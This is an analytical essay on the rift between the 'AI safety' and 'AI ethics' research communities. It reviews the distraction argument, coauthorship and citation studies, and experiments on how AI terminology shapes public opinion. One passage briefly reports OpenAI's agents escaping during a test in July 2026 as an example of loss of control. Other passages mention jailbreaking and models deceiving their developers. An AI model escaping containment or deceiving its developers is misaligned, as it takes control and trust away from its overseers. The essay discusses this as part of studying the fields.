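Engineers were working on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks long before anyone applied the word to superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that the recent focus on existential risk has narrowed the term and perhaps overshadowed decades of this work. They sorted 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, into eight categories by the risk each addressed. The largest category dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The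 smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes the work closest to Yudkowsky's worries, on machines that let people correct them or that can alter their own code.

The count depends a good deal on the search method. The search covered papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and it left out the online forums where people who fear extinction do much of their writing. The results show that many researchers do ordinary safety engineering on AI, but they don't show what people mean when they call their field "AI safety".

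Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the narrow meaning of "AI safety" can exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. They think it may also turn people who doubt the risk of extinction against safety measures in general. That last effect would be serious, but a review of papers can't measure it.

Yudkowsky gave up on the word "safety" because its meaning had become too broad. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported that he and others in the industry were uneasy about companies putting bias and diversity under the heading of safety, which could politicize the word. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, recommended naming the specific problem: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Yudkowsky's own replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", is too specific for a company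 to apply to a filter on rude answers. It also excludes work that others would call safety, such as getting a self-driving car to read a sign covered in snow.

Both complaints can be true because they are about how different groups used the word "safety". Researchers and journalists were narrowing it to mean preventing human extinction, while companies were widening it to cover almost anything embarrassing a chatbot might say.

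The reputation of "alignment", a term many safety researchers took up in the 2010s, has also risen and fallen. The Real Artificial Intelligence's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." The writer, who has been in the field for years, thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. This is one conversation, but it suggests that a new name doesn't protect researchers for long if people object to the work itself.

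### The distraction argument

The ethics camp's main complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the argument together from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so they have a side, but they set the steps out clearly enough for a reader to check:

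1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies frame public debate around the future. And it leads politicians to concentrate on laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harm AI does today.
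3. So it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But their best reply is that ChatGPT had just come out, which would explain both the investment and the fear, because everyone can see that cause.

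Executives are also prominent in the debate, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that rich industries have always influenced policy, and that tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down. This is a fair account of where the power comes from, but it doesn't rule out that AI executives have found a new use for it.

They are less convincing on how companies frame the debate. They note that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company that publicly apologises for a scandal may still prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future.

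Their evidence about politicians comes largely from California, whose governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk in 2025, so the example is now less clear-cut. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

The second premise matters most, and it works only if the total amount of attention is fixed. In Häggström's example, the public gives 100 units of attention to the dangers of AI, 20 to safety and 80 to ethics, and then an open letter brings safety 10 more. If the total stays at 100, ethics drops to 70. If the letter also raises interest in AI generally and the total reaches 115, ethics rises to 85. Ethics loses attention only if the total grows by less than attention to safety does.

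Even if ethics rose to 85 after the letter, the letter might have set it back, because ethics might have reached 90 without it. Judging the letter's effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

Whether the distraction argument holds probably also depends on what the camps are competing for. Newspapers can print more articles about AI and readers can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee can hear only so many witnesses and a foundation has a fixed annual budget. The argument could therefore be wrong about the public and right about committees and funders. Researchers need to test the two cases separately, using experiments on readers for the first and records of what governments and funders did for the second.

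People who call extinction risk a "distraction" also assume part of what they need to prove. A fire alarm interrupts a meeting, but it isn't a distraction if the building is on fire. Whether extinction risk is a distraction depends on how likely extinction is, and Häggström thinks the two camps should be arguing about that.

### What safety researchers complain about

Häggström found that requests for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of taking all the attention. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever object to work on bias, but they do object to being told that their own work is harmful and should stop.

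He is describing his own side, and the timing may explain some of the difference. In the spring of 2023, safety was getting the headlines, so its researchers didn't need to ask for attention. Bristow and colleagues also found safety researchers who compare work on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*, and others who dismiss it as "pet issues".

Safety researchers have a better complaint, which is that ethics researchers dismiss the risk without an argument. Bristow and colleagues list some of the words ethics researchers use for the risk, including "fetish" and "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. Calling a language model "spicy autocorrect" similarly annoys safety researchers because it doesn't address whether the model could become the basis of an agent that acts on its own.

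Häggström suggests two possible reasons why ethics researchers do this. Some got into the habit of opening their talks with a joke about the Terminator. Others see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, so they have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. His account is also a little like the TESCREAL label, since it explains people's beliefs by who they associate with and leaves open whether they are right.

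### More than two sides

Bristow and colleagues think the division into two camps is a false binary. People disagree about whether intelligence can be measured, whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, and how much anyone can steer a technology, and their answers don't divide neatly into two groups. Open-source programmers, security specialists and people in poorer countries have concerns that neither "AI safety" nor "AI ethics" covers, and the political left and right each include people who take rogue AI seriously and people who don't.

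The two camps also have a lot in common. Both think technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough, and they support many of the same regulations. Both worry that mistakes built into AI now will be hard to undo later. Still, the topic is sensitive. Bristow and colleagues presented a short version of their case at AIES in October 2024, but in the full version they withheld some references and didn't name the people who had given them comments because of that sensitivity.

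In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) argues that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings and that the camps should unite against the accelerationists. In an earlier version of the essay, he noted that any two of the three groups can ally against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell (not the Mitchell of the parrots paper) argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists, while Häggström prefers to group them with ethics researchers, since both want companies to be more careful. Scott Alexander had made a similar appeal in December 2022, when users were tricking the new ChatGPT into giving drug recipes and racist abuse. He wrote that people who wanted less racist AI and people who didn't want AI to kill them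 faced the same problem, that the companies couldn't control what they had built.

The argument is a good one for cooperating on particular laws, but a lasting alliance would be difficult because many safety researchers work for the companies that ethics researchers most distrust. Häggström sees the opponent as someone like LeCun, who wants fewer restrictions, while Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" see it as the whole industry, including the parts that publish safety research.

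### What they would still disagree about

Even without the two names, the camps would disagree about how likely it is that anyone will build a machine nobody can control, and about how to weigh a small chance of enormous harm. Suppose one programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, and another, for the same money, would certainly prevent 100,000 deaths among very poor people. With eight billion people alive, the first would save 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Someone who only adds up lives will choose the first. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off may choose the second, and so may someone who doesn't believe anyone can know a number like one in ten thousand.

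The two camps also disagree about who causes the harm. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors blame people and corporations, while safety researchers expect that a machine may one day do something that no person or corporation wanted. When OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July 2026, the escape could accurately be called either a loss of control over a machine or a company's failure to secure its product. But the two descriptions lead to different remedies. Making companies pay for the damage they cause works well for a biased hiring program, because the victims can go to court. It can't compensate anyone after human extinction, so people who fear extinction want governments to step in before the machine exists.

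The two camps also disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Many safety researchers hope that someone will eventually build it, once it is safe. Torres considers it a Western and colonial project that would be wrong even if it worked as planned. Torres therefore agrees more with Yudkowsky than with most people who work at AI companies about whether anyone should be building it now.

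## Does the research literature show two camps?

The 2023 quarrels involved a small number of prominent people writing open letters, posts and essays. Thousands of less famous researchers publish on the same subjects, and their papers show whom they work with and whose ideas they discuss. Two recent studies used this information to test whether the division extends beyond the people who argue about it in public.

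### Sorting papers by their words

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences covered machine learning or language technology in general, but the twelve included the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES.

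Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "gender bias" and "facial recognition". The keywords matched 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen each title and abstract and discard papers that weren't mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

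They then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number it matched from both lists. A paper that matched "red teaming", "guardrails" and "gender bias" would score two thirds. Papers that scored 1 were "pure" safety, those that scored 0 were "pure" ethics, and anything in between was "mixed". They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

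| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

These groups only roughly match the camps that quarrelled in 2023. "Hate speech" is an ethics keyword, so an engineer who builds a filter for abusive posts can count as an ethics researcher. "Jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into breaking its rules, is a safety keyword, and many people who study it may have no opinion about extinction. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the papers, so more than half of the pure ethics papers must have come from other conferences.

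The last row of the table shows that 51 percent of authors with two or more papers were mixed, which fits poorly with the idea of two camps. But if everyone had written exactly two papers, drawn at random from this collection, about 41 percent (0.446² + 0.459²) would have been pure and 59 percent mixed. Authors with more papers would have been mixed even more often. So researchers do specialise, but about half of those who publish repeatedly have used both vocabularies.

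A researcher can use both vocabularies without working in both fields. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a safety researcher who uses it once is counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller had also asked the language model to assign each paper to a field by its main topic. They could have avoided this problem by using those assignments, but they classified the papers by keywords.

### Where the 83 percent comes from

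Roytburg and Miller linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out the 78 percent of authors who had only one paper in the collection. They report that homophily, the share of links that join people in the same camp, was 83.1 percent. It was 73.5 percent for links involving safety researchers and 68.2 percent for links involving ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either camp because of how the links are counted. A link between the camps counts once in the overall figure, but it counts against each camp in the separate figures. If there are 100 links between the camps, safety researchers need about 277 links among themselves to reach 73.5 percent, and ethics researchers need about 214 to reach 68.2 percent. Roughly 492 of the 592 links are then within camps, which is 83.1 percent. The same calculation reproduces the overall figure for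 a second network in the study, so Roytburg and Miller almost certainly used this method.

If people paired up at random with links in these proportions, homophily would be about 51 percent, so 83 percent is far above chance. But the separate figures for each camp are a better guide to an individual's working life. About seven in ten of a typical camp's links stay inside it and three in ten go to the other camp, which is considerable contact between two reputedly hostile communities.

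How Roytburg and Miller classified mixed authors is harder to work out. They describe the links within camps as joining people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". By their own definitions, though, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper would have had to match neither safety nor ethics keywords. If the network contained only pure authors, homophily would be 100 percent. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have put mixed authors into one camp or the other, presumably according to which list supplied more of their keywords, but they don't explain this. Someone whose keywords were 55 percent safety and 45 percent ethics may have counted simply as a safety researcher.

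### How coauthors come to match

Sorting people by the words in their papers also automatically raises homophily, because coauthors share at least one paper and that paper helps determine each person's label.

Suppose researchers ignored the camps, and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. Two people have written three papers each, including one together, and each gets the label that fits most of their papers. If the joint paper is about safety, each has a three in four chance of the safety label, since they miss it only if both of their other papers are about ethics. Their labels will match with a probability of (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 percent. If they wrote two of their three papers together, the probability rises to 75 percent. Homophily is well above half in this example even though neither person prefers their own camp.

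Roytburg and Miller checked their results against two null models, which are versions of the network with some of its structure randomised. The first kept every link between authors but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The second kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. Roytburg and Miller generated 1,000 versions of each, and the real network had significantly higher homophily than either.

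Neither null model deals with the problem in the coin-toss example. Shuffling the labels or the links breaks the connection between an author's label and the coauthors of the papers that determined it, so the baseline leaves out the resemblance that coauthorship automatically creates. A fairer test would shuffle the topics among the papers, relabel the authors, and then measure homophily. The result would probably be between 51 and 83 percent, but Roytburg and Miller didn't run this test, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain.

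Even if homophily still appeared in a fairer test, it wouldn't show that researchers avoid the other camp. Roytburg and Miller call their result evidence of "a powerful in-group preference", but research on gender illustrates how such a pattern can arise without one. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, imagine two small fields, one with many more women than the other. Within each field, men and women write together at least about as often as chance would predict. If the two fields are pooled, men appear to write mostly with men and women with women, only because people work with others in their own field.

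Wang and colleagues then measured how far this applies to real papers. They subtracted the chance that a woman's coauthor is a man from the chance that a man's coauthor is a man. The result is 0 if gender makes no difference and 1 if men and women never write together. Across 252,413 papers from the JSTOR archive, the difference was 0.11. It would have been 0.05 even if everyone had ignored gender when choosing coauthors within their own specialism. Only the remaining 0.06 could reflect a preference, and Wang and colleagues add that some of it may be due to other characteristics they couldn't observe.

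They could separate preference from subject because a person's gender is distinct from the subject they study. The safety and ethics groups, however, are defined by subject. People who study bias in face recognition write papers with each other, and they would do so whatever their field was called.

### How many steps apart?

Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the camps are. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, two people who share a coauthor are two steps apart, and so on. Of all possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

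This is a real gap but a modest one, and the figures for each camp complicate it.

| Pair | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Safety researchers were closely connected to one another, while ethics researchers were scattered. Within five steps, an ethics researcher was more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. This is not the pattern expected of two tight, separate clusters, where pairs within each camp should be better connected than mixed pairs. Within seven steps, the difference between same-camp and cross-camp pairs was no longer statistically significant.

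Roytburg and Miller also claim that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The 1 percent of authors with the most coauthors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were random. Authors with many coauthors are on most of the shortest paths in almost any coauthor network, just as large airports are on most air routes, so only about five percentage points have anything to do with safety and ethics.

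Roytburg and Miller's figures don't support their claim that removing the best-connected authors damages these paths much faster in the real network than in the randomised ones. After they removed 100 authors, the share of paths running through the top 1 percent fell to zero in the real network and in both kinds of randomised network. The share running through the top 5 percent fell from 88.1 to 81.8 percent in the real network, but from 77.0 to 44.2 percent in the randomised network with rewired links. The abstract also attributes the top 5 percent's share to papers, although the table counts authors, and they kept that wording when they published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026.

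Removing the 400 best-connected authors did raise homophily among the rest, from 83.1 to 90.7 percent, so prolific researchers are more likely than others to work with both camps. The second network, which links papers that share an author, suggests the same. Only 46.5 percent of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers, so safety papers shared authors with ethics papers slightly more often than with one another. That is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of the literature as "deeply insular".

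### Whether each field discusses the other

Researchers in the two fields can work separately and still read one another's papers. In a study first posted in March 2026 and revised that October, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers for what they say about the other field. Their collection of safety papers includes some from labs such as Anthropic and MIRI, so it is closer than Roytburg and Miller's to the camp people argue about.

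They rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. "Integration" is how far it brings together the concerns of both fields. Scores of 1 or 2 counted as low and 3 or 4 as high, which gives four combinations. Nineteen papers had no full text online, so the counts cover the other 3,536.

| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
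| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | – | – | 3,373 |
| Coexistence (both sets of concerns, side by side) | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Bridging (a shared problem or method) | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Confrontation (rejects the other field's approach) | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Most of the ethics and safety papers (95.4 percent) don't engage with the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to it.

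The 95.4 percent figure needs care because the standard for engagement was high. A paper that cited the other field in passing scored 2, which counted as low. An ethics paper about training models on human feedback, a technique that safety researchers helped to develop, scored 1 unless it also discussed safety as a field. Most technical papers report a method and results, and don't need to discuss anyone's priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't rate any other pair of neighbouring fields, so it isn't clear that 95.4 percent is unusual.

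They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into safety research, because they weren't sure what the term covers. This may have excluded some of the papers most likely to connect the two fields.

### How reliable was the judge?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score the 3,536 papers instead of reading them all themselves. They gave it each paper with a description of every score and asked for two scores, up to three short quotations as evidence, and a few sentences of explanation. The scales had four points so that the model would have no middle score to default to in uncertain cases.

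To check the results, they scored 272 papers by hand: the 172 that the model had put in one of the three rare categories and 100 picked at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If p is the share of cases on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). Suppose two judges each think that 10 percent of papers engage with the other field. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent of papers. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

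(Roytburg and Miller also report kappas, of over 0.9, for the filter that removed irrelevant papers. But one of these is 0.925 for 111 agreements in 120 cases, which is just the percentage. The true kappas must be lower.)

At first, kappa between Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores and the model's was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures are mediocre, but the sample was full of borderline papers, so agreement over the whole collection may have been better. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's explanations wherever their scores differed from the model's, and changed their own if they found the explanations convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. These later figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's, and a fluent explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer.

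Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also checked only a small share of the category that held most of the papers, reading 100 of the roughly 3,360 that the model had first classed as disengaged. Even if the model had been right about all 100, its error rate across the category could still have been as high as 3 percent, or about 100 papers. Correcting that many errors would leave disengagement above 92 percent, so the main finding would hold, but the number of papers in the rare categories would rise by more than half.

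### Few hostile papers

Only 32 of the 3,536 papers (0.9%) rejected the other field's approach outright. People who followed the arguments of 2023 would probably have guessed many more.

Rejection was more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent). Some of these ethics papers argue that fears of losing control of AI rest on the assumption that it has abilities that systems in use often lack. Others make the distraction argument. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5 percent of the ethics papers confront it, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers. This fits Häggström's impression that the ethics camp makes most of the requests for the other side to be quiet, and it is better evidence than his, which came from people he happened to know. Safety papers were about twice as likely to include ethical concerns alongside their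 own without discussing ethics researchers' views on them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record the position that each of the 163 papers in the rare categories took on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 such positions, 71 percent endorsed the risk or remedy, 26 percent accepted it with conditions, and only 1.36 percent, about 17, disputed it. Nobody checked this coding independently, so the exact percentages may be off, but open disagreement would have to be many times more common than the model recorded to make up a large share of the positions.

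The two fields engage with each other most over values. About a quarter of the bridging papers and three eighths of the confrontational ones discuss how to train a model to follow human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers tend to use a safety technique to answer an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow. Confrontational papers tend to deny that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target. About a fifth of the disengaged papers are about making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers are. Researchers who work on robustness may never have had a reason to argue with the other field.

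Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study is good evidence that open hostility takes up very little of the research literature, but it can't show what researchers say about one another elsewhere. Academic reviewers discourage insults, and people who are angry with another field can post about it the same day instead of waiting months for a conference. Neither the pause letter nor DAIR's statement against it was a conference paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. They also left out funding and lobbying, which they say may be the main causes of confrontation.

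### Divisions inside AI safety

A smaller study shows that the safety camp has divisions of its own. Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and mapped who had written with whom. They described the results in a post, *What holds AI safety together*, and asked readers to help check their list.

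More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Academics and company employees formed separate clusters within it, connected by people who had worked in more than one place. These people were under 10 percent of the authors, but they made up over 60 percent of those who most often lay on the shortest path between two other authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions but were less central than the leading universities, because their employees wrote more often with one another. Thieser and her co-author concluded that AI safety is less like a unified field than a "trading zone", where institutions exchange money, knowledge and legitimacy while staying independent.

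The connectedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the papers averaged at least nine authors each and a single paper links all its authors. Thieser and her co-author also chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their selection against reading lists, so the selection was likely to include people who already knew one another. One reader pointed out that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had by itself contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested that universities might look central only because such programmes borrow their mentors from elsewhere.

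The study includes no ethics papers, so it can't measure the distance between the camps. But it does show that coauthorship can divide for reasons unrelated to a disputed label, since company employees mostly write papers with their colleagues.

### Could the names have caused the separation?

The two larger studies define safety and ethics differently and measure different things, but both find that researchers in the two fields mostly work separately, which is probably true. Researchers in each field say little about the other, and the studies found very little open conflict. They did find a good deal of contact through prolific authors.

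Neither study can show that the names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" caused the separation, because the two fields would probably be separate anyway. Someone who tests whether hiring software discriminates needs different data, and usually different colleagues, from someone who studies whether a model will deceive its developers.

The names could have a separate effect where both fields work on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several such problems, including poor benchmarks, malicious use, and the difficulty of explaining what a model is doing. When working on explanation, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a person affected by a decision, such as an applicant refused a loan, gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers tend to look inside a model for ways to monitor and control it. Both groups use some of the same tools, such as maps of which parts of an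 input most affected the output. If researchers from the two fields who use the same tool on similar models still rarely wrote together, the difference in subject would be a less convincing explanation for their separation. But they might also work in different departments or depend on different donors, so this comparison would not isolate the effect of the names.

Conferences are a more direct example of labels being used to sort research. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together, and noticed that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics topics into separate tracks. But organisers have to divide several hundred submissions somehow, and Roytburg and Miller don't report that the tracks discouraged anyone from submitting joint work.

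Timing might help, but both fields had their names by 2018 and the papers Roytburg and Miller collected start in 2020, so they have no data from before the names to compare. They also combined all six years into one network. They could have measured homophily year by year to see whether researchers collaborated less across the fields after the open letters of spring 2023 made the two names into opposing sides. Their collection grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, which is probably enough for a rough answer. A fall in joint work after 2023 would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had come out a few months before the letters and brought many new people into both fields, most of whom had never worked with anyone in either.

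## Do labels change what the public thinks?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the label "doomer", "stochastic parrot" or "AI safety" in a text and compares how readers respond. But several teams have tested other words for AI, and others have tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does.

### One machine, several names

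Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included two experiments on wording in a 2019 survey of 2,000 Americans for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In the first, they asked people which of ten products use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", choosing one of the four terms at random for each person. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten products, including Google Search and driverless cars. People asked about "automation" selected about one more product, on average, than people asked about "AI".

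This is weak evidence that words mislead anyone, because the four terms mean different things. A factory robot is an example of robotics but may not use machine learning, so some of the people who answered differently were correct.

Respondents in the second experiment rated their agreement that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" needed careful management, on a scale from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement). The averages were 1.49, 1.46 and 1.40, and chance could easily explain the differences. About 82 percent of all respondents agreed, so a word could have lowered support much more than it could have raised it.

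A paper from Germany, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), found larger effects. It tested different names for software that makes decisions about people or helps others make them. The first study used ten names, including "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", and asked 397 participants what they thought something with that name was like. The second, with 622 participants, reused short stories from an earlier experiment, in which software hires people or schedules their work, and changed only what the software was called. The name affected how complex the software seemed and how much people trusted it.

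Langer and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people in such studies usually learn very little about the machine, so they have to rely on its name. If that is right, labels should matter most to people who know least about what the label refers to. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years can weigh the label "fancy autocomplete" against plenty of evidence about what the chatbot can do. But a reader who comes across "the AI doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky" and has never heard of him has only the label to go on. "Doomer" may therefore influence the public more than "stochastic parrot" does, but nobody has tested this guess.

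### Human-like words and plain ones

Many critics of the AI industry, including Emily Bender, object to saying that a machine "thinks" or "knows" things because they worry that such language leads people to trust machines too much. Bender helped test this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, made up eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two shopping apps, and wrote two short advertisements for each product, one that described it in human terms and one that didn't. They showed 954 people the pairs, with one product in each pair described in human terms and the other not, and asked which product they would trust more, which would work better for its users, or both.

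On trust, people chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51 percent to 49. Chance would often produce a gap of that size. With nearly 5,000 choices, the study would probably have detected a real preference of more than two or three percentage points. The result is more convincing because it comes from critics of human-like language, who presumably expected to find an effect.

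Human-like wording did better, however, for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and worse for drones in the first of two rounds but not the second. Of the 32 comparisons of this kind that Inie and colleagues made, five passed the usual test of significance, when one or two would be expected to pass by chance, so the wording may matter for some products. Age was the only personal characteristic linked to the preference, mainly because people aged 61 to 65 preferred the human-like versions. That is hard to explain, since no other age group showed a clear overall preference.

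A newer experiment used longer texts and asked about more than trust. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". In the same passage, others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions on who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society.

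For each of 13 outcomes, Hou and colleagues compared how well the data fitted two hypotheses, that the wording mattered and that it didn't. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and were unclear on the other. However, an experiment with about 360 people in each group would often miss an effect smaller than roughly a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

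To check whether a single reading could change people's minds, the researchers gave 97 other people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. These readers came away with a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't. The readers also seemed less confident in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and people might have given more pessimistic answers to the second set anyway. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed opinions about humans losing control of AI, where one might expect such articles to matter most.

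These experiments used milder language than the labels people argue about. "The mechanisms behind them" is neutral, while "stochastic parrot" is an insult and a theory as well as a description. Still, the plain versions are close to how Bender would like journalists to write about AI, and reading them didn't noticeably lower people's opinion of AI.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the "fancy autocomplete" label. The researchers made three videos, each about five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The "machines" video explained how a model generates text, which is roughly the explanation behind the autocomplete label. The researchers asked 470 Americans, some of whom had watched no video, to what extent they thought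 language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as forming intentions or feeling tired.

People who had watched the "companions" video credited the models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. The "machines" and "tools" videos didn't change these beliefs. A second study, with 604 people nine months later, found the same pattern. It also found that people who had watched the "machines" video were less likely to rely on a model's answer when the answer contradicted itself. So explaining how the machine works didn't make people think it had less of a mind, but it did make them somewhat more careful, which is what many critics want.

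FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for plain definitions. The institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, gave each of 250 people one of five short definitions that described AI as a way of finding patterns in data. Their understanding of AI improved afterwards, and the two best definitions also made people less likely to describe AI as sentient. But one of those two included the statement that AI has no awareness or consciousness "like humans do", which gave people the answer. The study also had no comparison group that read no definition, so answering the same nine questions twice might account for part of the improvement.

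### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who hear a lot about extinction should worry less about bias, job losses and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this by varying what people read about, so its results concern stories and arguments more than labels.

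Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about the harm it does now, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same for all three subjects.

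Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. This table gives the average effect of reading about existential risk.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
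| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, both figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were still statistically significant. The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. In the first experiment, they also made people slightly more worried about present harms rather than distracting them from those harms.

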